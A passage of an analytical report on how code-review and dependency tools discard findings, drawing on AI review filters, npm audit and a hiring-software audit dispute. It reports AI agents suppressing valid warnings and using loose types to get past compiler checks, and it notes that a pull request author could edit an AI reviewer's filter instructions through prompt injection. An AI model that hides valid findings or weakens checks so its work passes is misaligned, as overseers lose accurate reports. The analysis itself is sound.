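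The documentation exclusion could cover a pull request that adds a harmful instruction to an AI agent skill's SKILL.md, because that file is markdown. Claude might treat the file as more than documentation, but the prompt doesn't include an instruction to make that distinction.

#### What users can find out

Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, the guide to the GitHub action, lists some of the exclusions, including denial of service, rate limiting and memory exhaustion. A user who reads it will know that a clean result does not cover these.

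The documentation is misleading about third-party libraries. The same guide lists "Vulnerable dependencies" among the problems the action detects, and Anthropic's help page *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code* states that both the command and the action check for known issues in third-party packages. But the command's prompt contains an instruction not to report vulnerabilities from outdated libraries. Claude could still flag other dependency problems, such as a package whose name imitates a popular one, but most users would expect a dependency check to find known flaws in old versions.

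The prompt limits Claude's reply to a report that gives the file, line, severity, explanation and recommended fix for each finding. That format has no place for the excluded categories or the number of candidate findings that Claude dropped. The GitHub action also saves a results file by default, but its guide doesn't specify whether that file includes discarded findings.

The help page warns that these reviews should complement manual review and existing security practices, not replace them. This is good advice, but it doesn't specify which other checks users need.

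### A change with two problems

Suppose a developer adds an invoice search to a company's website. One of the changed files contains these lines:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE note LIKE '%" + text + "%'"
rows = db.execute(query)
```

The variable `text` holds whatever a visitor types into the search box. A visitor could type a fragment of SQL, the language of database queries, and change what the query does. This attack, called SQL injection, could expose every customer's invoices.

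The developer also adds version 1.2 of a fictional library, `invoice-pdf`, to the project's list of packages. That version has a published vulnerability that lets a specially written invoice run code on the server. Version 1.3 fixes it.

SQL injection is the first problem on the prompt's list. Claude can follow the visitor's text from the search box to the query, and the finding would probably get a high score in the second sub-task. The report would then identify the line and recommend a safer way to build the query.

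The library is at least as dangerous, and because its vulnerability has been published, there is little doubt about it. But the prompt excludes this kind of problem, however confident Claude is. Once the developer fixes the query and runs the command again, it could return no findings while the vulnerable library is still in place.

A separate dependency checker would probably catch the library. The exclusion is reasonable for a project that runs one, because a second warning about the same package would waste time. But the prompt was written on the assumption that somebody manages libraries separately, and if that's wrong, nothing in the report would alert the developer.

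GitHub's Copilot, another coding agent, has an experimental command with the same name. GitHub (2026) states that the command complements its code scanning, dependency alerts and search for leaked passwords but does not rely on them. A user can tell from this that other checks exist and that the command hasn't run them. GitHub also says the command looks for dependencies without a fixed version and for attacks on AI systems through untrusted text. The invented library has a fixed version, so the version check alone would not catch it.

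### How many real problems a filter removes

Anthropic's two guides don't state how many true findings the review discards. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured this for other filters at the Chinese technology company Tencent.

Tencent's own scanner, BkCheck, examines each change to the company's code. Developers review every alarm, and a different reviewer checks the ones they call false. Each review takes about 10 minutes. Du and colleagues collected alarms from Tencent's advertising business between September 2024 and June 2025, and kept the three most common kinds: using a missing value, reading or writing outside a block of memory, and dividing by zero. After removing duplicates and cases with missing code, they had 433 alarms, of which 328 were false and 105 were real bugs.

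They then used four language models to judge the alarms. Some methods only changed the prompt, such as by adding worked examples. Two others combined the model with static analysis. LLM4SA gives the model the scanner's report and hundreds of lines of surrounding code. LLM4PFA works out which conditions must hold for the program to reach the suspected bug, and has the model check whether they can all be true. For example, if a program stops whenever `count` is zero, a later division by `count` is safe, so an alarm about it is false.

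The results for one of the models, Claude Opus 4, show how much the method matters:

| Method | False alarms removed | Real bugs wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 26% | 17% |
| Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 25% | 6% |
| Prompt describing the kinds of bug | 60% | 13% |
| Prompt with worked examples | 72% | 26% |
| LLM4SA | 89% | 28% |
| LLM4PFA | 94% | 12% |

LLM4PFA did best overall. Across the four models, it removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, but also 12% to 25% of the real bugs.

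#### Why the lost bugs matter most

Checking a false alarm takes a developer 10 or 20 minutes, but if the filter removes a real bug from the report, the developer has no reason to look for it, and it may stay in the program for years.

Overall accuracy can hide this loss. LineVul, an older tool in the study, classified every alarm as false. It found no real bugs but was 76% accurate, because 76% of the alarms were false.

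A list of discarded alarms can also be mostly correct and still contain a large share of the real bugs. With GPT-4o, LLM4PFA discarded about 348 alarms, and 93% of them were false. The other 7% were about 26 real bugs, a quarter of all the real bugs in the set.

Comparing two of the models shows what a more cautious filter costs. These numbers are calculated from the study's rounded rates, so they are approximate:

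| LLM4PFA with | Alarms left to read | Real bugs kept | Real bugs lost | Time for one round of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 433 | 105 | 0 | 72 hours |
| Claude Opus 4 | 111 | 92 | 13 | 19 hours |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 79 | 26 | 14 hours |

Claude Opus 4 kept 26 more alarms than GPT-4o, and half of them were real bugs. Reading them would take a little over four hours, or about 20 minutes for each extra bug. That would be well worth the time for most companies, but a team that judged the filters by the number of false alarms removed would choose GPT-4o.

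Du and colleagues note that companies expect a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs. None of the LLM4PFA results reached that level, so they conclude that some manual review is still necessary. They also suggest that the filter could replace one of Tencent's two rounds of review. This would be fairly safe if people still checked the alarms the model classified as false, but otherwise the company would miss the bugs in the table.

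The same models could instead speed up human review. Their explanations of their judgments cut the time a person needs to check an alarm from about 10 minutes to about 3. At that speed, one person could read all 433 alarms in about 22 hours, without discarding any. Reading only the 111 alarms that the best filter left would take about 18.5 hours at 10 minutes each. A team could also combine the two approaches, starting with the alarms the filter kept and reading the discarded ones later.

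These percentages may not apply elsewhere. The study covered three kinds of bug, mostly in C and C++ code from one company, and current models may discard fewer real bugs than those tested. But Du and colleagues excluded alarms with incomplete code, which a filter in daily use would have to judge. In the cases that every method got wrong, the function containing the alarm was on average 96 lines longer than usual for the dataset. A filter may therefore be least reliable in long, complicated code, where human reviewers also struggle.

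### An agent that repairs or suppresses

The Tencent filters only sorted alarms, but *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes an AI agent that also changes the code. The agent first decides whether a warning is true. If so, it tries to fix the problem, and if not, it adds a suppression.

Joos and colleagues tested the agent on 1,000 warnings that the code checker SonarQube had produced for 106 Java projects. The agent classified 304 as false positives and suppressed 303 of those. Only about 3% of the 1,000 warnings concerned security, and most of the rest were about code quality.

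To decide whether a warning is a false positive, the agent assesses whether the warning is correct, whether the developer may have broken the rule on purpose, and whether a fix would break the program. It could therefore suppress an accurate warning because it judges the violation deliberate.

In one case the agent was right to suppress a warning. SonarQube had flagged a method called `compareNewerIsGreater` for passing two version numbers to another method in reverse order. The agent checked how the project used both methods, concluded that the reversal was deliberate, and added a suppression with a short explanation.

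#### Why passing tests prove little

After each change, the system checks that the project still builds, that the warning is gone, that no new warnings have appeared, and that the project's tests pass. Joos and colleagues call a change "plausible" if it passes these checks, and 96.8% of the changes passed.

These checks are useful for repairs because a bad repair often breaks something. Without them, the system would have accepted 249 faulty changes. But they can't detect a wrong suppression, because adding a comment doesn't change the build or test results, and it removes the warning whether or not the warning was correct.

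The agent produced plausible changes for all 12 warnings that SonarQube classed as vulnerabilities, but it may not have repaired all of them, because "plausible" changes include suppressions.

To measure accuracy, one of the three researchers inspected 291 warnings, one for each SonarQube rule in the set, and discussed unclear cases with the others. The agent had classified 91.8% of them correctly, but its mistakes were mostly of one kind:

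| Agent's decision | Warnings inspected | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, so repair | 191 | 186 | 5 |
| False, so suppress | 100 | 81 | 19 |

Nearly one in five of the inspected warnings that the agent suppressed were valid. The agent wrongly classed about 9% of the sample's 205 valid warnings as false. This is a smaller share than in the Tencent study, but the warnings were of a different kind, and the researcher who checked them had read the agent's reasoning, which may have made its decisions look more convincing.

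Joos and colleagues point out that the agent tends to miss repairs rather than make unwanted changes to the program. That is the better mistake for a style warning, but it may be the worse one for a security warning, because a failed repair usually causes a visible error and a wrong suppression doesn't.

#### Why the agent suppresses single lines

SonarQube offers two ways to suppress a warning in Java. The comment `//NOSONAR` hides every warning on one line, while an annotation hides one kind of warning throughout a method or class. Joos and colleagues instruct the agent to prefer the comment, because the annotation may hide several existing warnings and warnings about code that developers add later. Their choice fits the evidence from Python, where suppressions covering a whole file caused most of the unintended hiding.

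If the agent uses the comment to hide a harmless naming warning, it also hides any security warning that SonarQube would later report on that line. A suppression limited to one rule on one line would be safer than either of SonarQube's two options, because the comment is limited only by line and the other option only by rule.

### Agents that switch off type checks

An agent can also avoid a warning by writing code that the checker doesn't examine closely. This is easy in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with added checks. Its compiler normally checks that a program uses each value in a way that suits its type, such as text or a number, but it doesn't check how the program uses a value with the type `any`. A misspelling such as `order.prcie` would then go unnoticed until the program ran and produced a wrong total.

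*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests by AI agents with 269 by people, all involving changes to types in TypeScript projects. The agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, and the people 0.24 times. The agents also made more use of assertions that a value is not missing and assertions that it has a particular type. Like `any`, both let code past the compiler's checks.

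Cursor added `any` about two and a half times as often as it removed it, while GitHub Copilot removed `any` more often than it added it. The averages are per pull request rather than per line of code, so part of the gap could be because the agents made larger changes.

#### What the acceptance rates mean

Project maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and rejected 42.6%. They accepted 25.3% of the people's and rejected only 2.6%. About 12% of the agents' requests and 72% of the people's were neither accepted nor rejected, so the agents' higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are too trusting of code written by AI.

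If those remaining requests were still undecided, maintainers accepted about 52% of the decided requests from agents and 91% of those from people, which reverses the comparison. The higher overall acceptance rate for agents would then mostly reflect that more of their requests had received a decision.

Lee and colleagues advise caution because agents and people may have worked on different tasks, and they note that a high acceptance rate does not prove that reviewers overlooked the problems. They are less careful when they conclude that agents "prioritize compilation success" over sound use of types, because their study counted what the agents wrote without examining why. An agent may use `any` to get past an error, or because it has seen a lot of code that does the same.

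These are type checks, not security scans, so the study doesn't show that agents suppress security findings more often than people do. An `any` may cause an ordinary bug, a vulnerability or no problem. The study does give a reason to look at how an agent made a check pass, because a project that compiles without errors has been checked less if much of its code uses `any`.

### When discarding findings is reasonable

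The argument for filtering is that findings don't improve security if nobody reads them. Du and colleagues found that more than 90% of Tencent's alarms were false when they included those they had dropped from their dataset, and a single scan could produce hundreds of alarms. At that rate, alert fatigue is likely. A filter that loses 12% of real bugs could still lead to more fixes than a full report that developers ignore.

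That argument depends on how carefully people would read the unfiltered report. Tencent's developers reviewed every alarm, so the filter would save them time but lose bugs. A team that reads only the first 50 alarms of each scan could see more bugs with the same filter. Teams would benefit from checking how much of each report they read before turning a filter on.

It should also measure what the filter removes, preferably by running the filter on alarms that people have already judged, as Du and colleagues did. Checking a few discarded alarms takes less work but is less reliable. LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 discarded about 322 alarms, 13 of them real bugs. A person who checked 50 of these at random would have about an 11% chance of finding no real bugs, and might then wrongly conclude that the filter was harmless.

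#### A record of what was removed

A filter does less damage when people can see what it removed. Anthropic has done more to show this in other products than in its security review command. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a paid service that also checks possible findings and filters out false positives before posting the rest. Teams can give it further instructions in a REVIEW.md file. Anthropic's example limits each review to five minor findings and asks how many others were left out, so readers at least know that they exist.

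Claude Security, a product for companies, goes further by keeping a history of every change to a finding. It shows whether someone dismissed the finding as a false positive, an accepted risk or a duplicate. This lets a later reader reopen a poor decision, but a note explaining the decision is optional, and without one the reader may have to guess the reason.

CodeCureAgent also records each suppression as a visible comment in the code, whereas the final `/security-review` report doesn't list the candidate findings that Claude drops.

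#### Who approves a suppression

An agent that suppresses a warning about code it wrote has approved its own work. Running the model again is only a partial safeguard. In `/security-review`, a separate sub-task judges each finding, but it uses the same list of exclusions, so it will not restore a problem that the list excludes.

Someone who submits a pull request may also be able to influence the filter. Anthropic warns that its GitHub action is not hardened against prompt injection and should be used only on trusted pull requests. The action can also read custom filtering instructions from a file, and Anthropic's sample configuration runs it on the pull request's version of the project. If the project contains that file, the submitter could edit the instructions in the same pull request that the action is about to review.

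AWS's Security Agent also lets a project exclude files through a filter file, but it reads that file from the project's main branch instead of the pull request, so a change to the filter has no effect until it is merged. This helps only if someone other than the author must approve the merge.

Security scores can add to the temptation to exclude findings. In an auditing tool from Nethermind, a finding that a user excludes stops counting towards the project's security score, whatever reason the user gives. Excluding a serious finding can therefore improve the project's verdict without any change to the code. The tool may show an excluded finding again if later changes seem to make it relevant, which gives some protection against outdated exclusions but not against those that were wrong when the user made them.

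When an agent suppresses a finding, the approver should be a person who neither wrote the change nor told the agent to make it. That person needs to see the original warning and the agent's reason, because passing tests don't show whether a suppression is right. For a time, OpenClaw required the user's approval when an agent changed audit suppressions with a shell command, but a user who had just told the agent to clear the warnings would not be an independent judge.

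Requiring approval for every suppression could cause alert fatigue, with people clicking through hundreds of requests about naming and style. Requiring it only for security warnings would be easier to sustain. Only 31 of the 1,000 warnings in the CodeCureAgent test concerned security, so even if the agent had tried to suppress all of them, a person could have reviewed all 31 in about five hours at Tencent's pace of 10 minutes per alarm.

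## npm audit: dependency alerts and alert fatigue

Claude Code's security review leaves known flaws in outdated libraries to other tools. JavaScript developers often check for these flaws with `npm audit`, a command built into the package manager npm. Since version 6, npm has also shown audit results after every installation, so many developers see them without running the command.

### How npm audit finds a problem

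According to npm's documentation, `npm audit` sends the registry the name and installed versions of each package in the project, including packages that other packages brought in. The registry returns every published advisory that covers one of those versions. The command doesn't read any package's code. npm also reports any package that accepts only vulnerable versions of a dependency, so one flaw can produce several findings.

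npm audit is fast and reliably shows whether a project contains a version with a published flaw, but it can't detect a flaw before the advisory exists. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) cites research that found a median delay of 17 days between a security fix and its advisory. During that time, npm audit can return a clean result even though anyone who reads the fix can work out what was wrong.

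A match also doesn't show that the project uses the flawed code. *From Noise to Signal* (Pu, Ying and Gu, 2026) traced 27 known vulnerabilities through the npm registry. One was in `template`, one of hundreds of functions in the lodash library. Of the 396,112 package versions that directly depended on a vulnerable version of lodash, a third never imported it, and only 2.9% called `template`. npm audit would match this flaw in the same way as one in debug, a much smaller library, where 72% of direct dependents called the vulnerable function.

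### What the options change

Suppose a fictional application called `shop` has these dependencies:

```
shop
├── web-server 2.0
│   └── url-parser 1.0    moderate advisory
└── build-tool 5.0        development only
    ├── glob-match 3.1    high advisory
    └── uploader 1.2      malicious, no advisory yet
```

Programmers use development dependencies such as `build-tool` to build or test a program, but these aren't part of the program when it runs. The option `--omit=dev` excludes them from the audit.

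The `--audit-level` option sets the lowest severity that makes the command fail, and automated checks use that failure to stop a build, but the option doesn't remove anything from the report. The table assumes that `web-server` and `build-tool` both accept fixed versions of their vulnerable dependencies, so npm doesn't also report `web-server` and `build-tool` themselves.

| Command | Findings in the report | Result of an automated check |
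|---|---|---|
| `npm audit` | url-parser, glob-match | Fail |
| `npm audit --audit-level=high` | url-parser, glob-match | Fail |
| `npm audit --audit-level=critical` | url-parser, glob-match | Pass |
| `npm audit --omit=dev` | url-parser | Fail |
| `npm audit --omit=dev --audit-level=high` | url-parser | Pass |

If the developer updates `url-parser` and runs `npm audit --omit=dev` again, the report will be empty even though `glob-match` is still installed. The malicious `uploader` doesn't appear in any of the reports because npm has no advisory for it.

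A developer can also omit packages by accident, because npm leaves out development dependencies by default when the environment variable `NODE_ENV` is set to `production`. A plain `npm audit` could therefore report two findings on a programmer's laptop and one on a server for the same project.

An earlier exclusion had a similar effect, though npm had a better reason for it. npm versions 5 and 6 removed every package with a slash in its name from the list they submitted, to avoid revealing the names of private packages. As a result, audits often failed to detect packages that were vulnerable because of their dependencies. npm dropped the rule in version 7.

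### The case against the alerts

Abramov (2021) called the `npm audit` command "broken by design". When he created a new project with Create React App, a tool that turns a programmer's code into static web pages, npm immediately reported five vulnerabilities, two of them high severity.

Two of the five alerts were repeats. The other three were for flaws that could make a program extremely slow if it received specially written input. But the input here was the developer's own settings, file paths and images, and an attacker who could change those could do far worse than slow down a build. Abramov also went through several months of npm audit reports that users had sent to the project, and every one seemed to be a false alarm for a build tool.

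No published count supports his best-known figure, a false-positive rate of "99%+" in many situations. Later studies found lower rates. Pu and colleagues checked npm audit's alarms for 12 small applications by hand and judged 32 of 53 (60%) false. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) found a rate of 92.0% in a manually checked case study of Grype and Trivy, two scanners that also match versions against advisories.

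These figures measure slightly different things. The two studies mostly count an alarm as false because the program can't reach the vulnerable code, whereas Abramov's alarms were false because no attacker could supply the input. In his first example, Create React App probably ran the flawed code, since it used the package containing it to read the project's settings. A tool that removed only alerts about unreachable code would have kept that alert.

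False alarms can also lead to harmful repairs. When Abramov ran `npm audit fix --force`, it replaced his project's main dependency with a three-year-old version that had real vulnerabilities.

#### Dependabot

The same dispute has since arisen over Dependabot, a GitHub service that alerts developers to vulnerable dependencies and opens pull requests to update them. In February 2026, Filippo Valsorda fixed a flaw in a Go cryptography library he maintains. The fix changed one line in a method that almost nobody uses. In *Turn Dependabot Off*, Valsorda writes that Dependabot then opened thousands of pull requests in projects the flaw didn't affect. One project didn't even import the part of the library containing the method.

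Valsorda recommends replacing Dependabot's alerts with a daily run of govulncheck, the Go scanner that Snyk had flagged as an unverifiable download (W012). Govulncheck reports a vulnerability only if the project's code appears to call the affected function. He argues that constant alerts teach developers to treat every vulnerability as a routine update. A real vulnerability may also require them to replace passwords or notify users, which they are unlikely to consider on the hundredth alert of the month.

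Valsorda's example is convincing for Go, whose vulnerability database lists the affected functions. Zhou and colleagues found that the main general databases often lack this information in a form tools can use, so a JavaScript or Python team can't simply copy his setup. Valsorda also isn't a neutral judge of govulncheck, since he pushed for its development when he led Go's security team.

Turning Dependabot off can also leave a project behind on updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites a 2017 finding that projects with automated pull requests updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects without them, although developers merged only about a third of the requests. In *Turn off dependabot?* (2025), a discussion of whether OpenStreetMap's website should stop using Dependabot, La Roux acknowledged the noise but called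 falling behind on updates a long-term risk. Valsorda suggests testing the project against the newest versions every day without adopting them. This reveals compatibility problems early, but someone still has to do the updates.

GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* (2026) admits that the default settings can flood a project with pull requests. It advises developers to group routine updates and make them less often, while keeping security fixes fast.

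### When the development tools are the target

Despite his examples, Abramov thought alerts about development tools mattered. He called development dependencies "perhaps one of the most dangerous" ways to attack a project, because they run with a high level of trust. He worried that developers would miss a real attack among dozens of irrelevant warnings.

Projects needed the Trivy scanner only during development, but *Every dependency you add is a supply chain attack waiting to happen* points out that its compromise in March 2026 led to the compromise of LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call language models. Build systems are attractive targets because many hold the credentials for publishing packages. *npms defaults are bad* (2026) describes npm publishing tokens as the prize in this kind of breach.

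In the `shop` example, `uploader` could steal such credentials from the developer's computer without becoming part of the finished application. Once npm had an advisory for it, plain `npm audit` would list it, but `npm audit --omit=dev` would not.

Abramov can be right about slow text matching in a build tool even if his critics are right that a team should still scan its build tools. A useful filter would hide problems like slow text matching in those tools but keep reports of malicious packages. None of npm's documented audit options can do this, because they sort packages by their role in the project and findings by severity.

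### Evidence on alert fatigue

Developers complain about the number of alerts. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026), a review of earlier studies, describes practitioners who receive large numbers of dependency alerts with too little information about whether anyone could exploit the flaws. It links this to scepticism and alert fatigue. Participants at an industry meeting reported in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) also described conflicting results from different scanners.

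These accounts show that developers feel overwhelmed, but they don't measure how many real vulnerabilities developers miss as a result. Better evidence on attention comes from the related fields of security monitoring and email.

#### Interviews with security analysts

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners from security operations centres, where analysts review alarms about possible attacks on an organisation's network. They also interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centres, five of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming, and four did not.

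The 99% in the title comes from one analyst, who said "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". It isn't a measured rate. Other participants gave quite different figures; one found 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

Many of these "false positives" were what Alahmadi and colleagues call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects a condition that the organisation has a legitimate reason for or has decided to accept, such as an outdated version of Java. Most irrelevant npm alerts are similar. The vulnerable version is installed, but the scanner doesn't account for how the project uses the package.

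The study by Alahmadi and colleagues was not designed to show that fatigue causes missed attacks. Senior managers helped recruit the participants, who weren't a random sample, and the researchers asked about alarms instead of testing responses to them. They mention the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target, whose security team took no action on a correct alarm, and suggest distrust of alarms as a possible reason.

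#### An experiment on rare attacks

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, measured missed attacks. Participants in a simulated office job each handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% (3, 15 or 60 emails) contained an attack. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, even allowing for how few there were. People get worse at detecting something when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

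The sample was only 33 people, all students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019). If the researchers divided them into equal groups, the 1% group saw only about 33 attacks in total, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Sawyer and Hancock conclude that a better email filter, by making attacks rarer, makes people more likely to fall for those that get through. The same effect is a reason to filter dependency alerts, because a good alert filter removes false alarms rather than attacks, so real problems make up a larger share of what developers read. If Abramov's figure is right, about 1% of the alerts in his situation are real, the same as the lowest attack rate in Sawyer and Hancock's experiment. In Pu and colleagues' 12 applications, 40% of alerts were real. Whether developers reading alerts behave like students reading email is an open question.

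### Ignoring, suppressing and narrowing

Developers who get too many alerts may ignore them, suppress them or narrow the scan. Any of these can produce a clean result while the vulnerable package remains installed.

A team that *ignores* alerts still has them on record. In the `shop` example, a team might set `--audit-level=critical` so that the two findings stop blocking its work. The build then passes, and most of the team may see only a green mark, but the log still contains both findings. Ignoring an alert may even be correct. An unmerged Dependabot pull request could mean that nobody read it, or that somebody did and found that the flaw didn't matter.

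The developer of `shop` might reasonably suppress the finding about `glob-match` because the build tool uses it only on the company's own files. If a colleague later uses the package to process visitors' searches, the suppression could hide a flaw that outsiders can now exploit, much as old comments did in the Python projects.

Abramov wanted package maintainers to be able to mark a vulnerability as irrelevant for their users, who already trust them enough to run their code. A format called VEX lets a software supplier make this kind of statement, for example that a product is "not affected" because it can't reach the vulnerable code. Zhou and colleagues caution that VEX communicates the supplier's conclusion but doesn't check it. The conclusion may also be poorly explained. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* tested 12 employees of a security operations centre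 on real alarms. They classified 83% correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. A later reader would need that justification to decide whether a suppression still made sense.

Some false alarms can't be suppressed safely. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer who appeared to sell folding tables. Each sale of a "drop table" set off a SQL injection alarm, because `DROP TABLE` is also a database command that deletes data. The team couldn't turn the alarm off without losing warnings about real attacks.

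*Narrowing* the scan leaves the least evidence, because the scanner never produces a finding. A user can do this openly with `--omit=dev`, but a package's author can do it for everyone who uses the package. Abramov noticed that tools such as Vite and Next.js had begun to copy their dependencies into their own packages. This made the tools faster to start and smaller to download. It also stopped the alerts, because npm no longer treated the copied code as separate packages, though any flaws in that code would remain.

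A project may also have no scan at all. Dependabot's security alerts rely on GitHub's dependency graph, which lists each project's dependencies. In *Users can now disable dependency graph for public repositories* (2025), GitHub announced that it would leave the graph off by default for new public projects and turn it off for inactive ones. An owner who sees no alerts therefore needs to check whether scanning is turned on.

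### The errors of reachability analysis

Reachability analysis narrows the report by checking whether the program can reach the vulnerable function. The tool builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, and follows the calls from the program's entry points. If no path leads to the vulnerable function, the tool drops the alert or lowers its priority.

This can remove many false alarms. Pu and colleagues' tool cut the false alarms for the 12 applications from 32 to 2 and kept all 21 true ones. Of the packages across the npm registry that a version match would flag, it classified an average of 68% as unable to reach the flaw. In Zhou and colleagues' study, call analysis removed only 61.9% of the false alarms. If 92 of 100 alerts are false, removing that share would leave 35 false alerts and 8 true ones, so about four in five would still be false.

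The more dangerous error is a missed call. JavaScript programs can choose a function while they run, as in `tools[name]()`, and a tool that only reads the code may not detect which function that is. In a separate test on seven projects, Pu and colleagues recorded 421 calls between packages as the programs ran. Their tool had found 274, or 65%. A missed call doesn't always matter, because another path may lead to the same function. But when it is the only path, the tool will wrongly report the vulnerability as unreachable. Some of the 68% may therefore be reachable.

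In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) checked static reachability verdicts by running the programs. Their tool had labelled 123 functions unreachable in asciinema, a Python program that records terminal sessions, but 113 of them ran. In a second program, 19 of the 24 functions labelled unreachable ran. Adding four missing calls to asciinema's call graph made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

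These rates are far too high to apply to Python programs in general, because the researchers deliberately chose two programs for which their tool and a handmade call graph disagreed. But they also cite an earlier study of npm projects in which a reachability tool missed 47.6% of the cases found by hand, so the problem isn't confined to their examples.

They tried to reduce the errors by adding a third verdict, "unknown", for functions where the graph looked incomplete. This changed the verdict for 62 of asciinema's 113 wrongly dismissed functions, but for none of the five security findings the tool had dismissed, although all five were in code that ran.

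Reachability tools also keep alerts they should drop. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compared two of them, including govulncheck, with expert judgments on 30 cases in Go. In 70% of the tools' false positives, the experts had concluded that the program couldn't reach the vulnerable code. Even a correct "reachable" verdict doesn't mean an attacker can use the flaw. *SCARVA* (2026) gives the example of MongoDB, a database that contains a reachable copy of vulnerable code from the Brotli compression library but never selects it under the default settings.

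The method also works poorly for malicious packages. In March 2026, npm still ran packages' installation scripts by default, unlike its rivals pnpm and Bun. A malicious installation script does its damage when the package is installed, whether or not the application calls the package's functions. A tool that looked only for calls from `shop` could dismiss `uploader` even after an advisory had identified it as malware.

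For these reasons, reachability is better suited to ranking alerts than to hiding them. In Valsorda's example, govulncheck's standard output reported no vulnerabilities affecting his code, but it also reported one in a package he imported and two in modules he required. A developer who doubts the call graph can ask for the details of all three.

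## HireVue and SOC 2: disputes over what an audit covered

An empty `npm audit` report doesn't list the packages the user excluded. An outside firm hired to audit a company's product or security normally records the audit's scope, meaning the systems, period and questions it examined. Readers of the full report can therefore see its limits, but many people see only a press release or a badge on a website.

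Two disputes, one about HireVue and one about Delve, show what can go wrong. HireVue sells software for assessing job applicants. Delve helps companies, including several AI companies, pass security audits.

### What ORCAA examined

In 2020 HireVue hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, to audit part of its software. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, later said the company had been open to any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use of the software. O'Neil told The Markup, for its article *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), that she could not comment. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) explains that the firm encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case because hard cases are more instructive.

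They settled on HireVue's pre-built assessments for people early in their careers, including students. Applicants answered interview questions on a webcam and played games that test mental abilities. Algorithms then scored them on eight competencies, such as communication and adaptability. In the audited case, the employer ranked applicants by these scores, invited the highest-ranked to an interview, rejected the lowest-ranked and had a person review the rest.

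ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates about how the assessments could fail. It also read HireVue's documents on how the company builds and tests its algorithms. It did not examine the code or the training data, according to The Markup, although Zuloaga said that HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access.

Interviews can uncover problems that a code review would miss. HireVue sent about 5% of videos to a human reviewer because they contained too little speech to score. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates gave more very short answers. HireVue began scoring short answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in human review rates. ORCAA does not report the scores those candidates then received, so it is unclear whether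 the change left them better off.

ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also found that the algorithms' scores matched those that trained reviewers or standard tests would have given, but published no figures for this. Whether high scorers do the job better was outside the audit's scope, and even a close match would not show that they do.

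### What HireVue announced

HireVue (2021) released the report on 12 January 2021 with a press release. The two documents differ on some important points:

| Point | ORCAA's report | HireVue's press release |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of the audit | "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms" | An audit of one assessment for early career candidates |
| How typical the case was | "not necessarily common or representative" | "a representative use case" |
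| What works as advertised | "The assessments", in a report on pre-built assessments | "[HireVue] assessments" |

The second row shows the clearest conflict. HireVue disclosed that ORCAA had looked at one kind of assessment, but the word "representative" suggests that the result also applies to the rest of its products. These included custom assessments (such as ones predicting an applicant's future sales), which ORCAA had explicitly excluded.

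The change in the third row is small but in the same direction. The press release put the added word in square brackets. *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021), a blog post from the same day, quoted ORCAA as writing "The HireVue assessments", without the brackets. The post did mention that the case was challenging, which is closer to the report.

ORCAA's own wording was not always careful either. In its summary, ORCAA wrote that HireVue "ensures that every assessment complies" with the main legal standard on race, ethnicity, gender and age. A reader could take that to cover assessments outside the audit. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word on which improvements it had completed, and disclosed this near the end.

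#### The objections and the reply

Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit to get good publicity. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, rejected the accusation, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors algorithms for bias, called ORCAA's analysis "very thoughtful" but objected to its use as marketing.

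HireVue answered that it had published the report and that its press release named the specific case. It also defended the word "representative", saying the case had "substantial overlap" with the assessments most candidates took. That may be true, but it is HireVue's judgment, and the company had presented it as a description of the audit even though the auditors had declined to make that claim.

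Publishing the eight-page document was also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people had to sign a legal agreement to read it, as VentureBeat noted. A reader in a hurry would probably have read only the press release.

The same press release announced that HireVue had removed visual analysis, such as scoring how an applicant's face moves, from new assessments. EPIC (2021), a privacy group that had filed a complaint about HireVue with the US Federal Trade Commission, reported this under a headline that HireVue "Halts Use of Facial Recognition". According to ORCAA's more precise report, HireVue was still removing these features from existing models as each came up for annual review.

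### Later audits of hiring software

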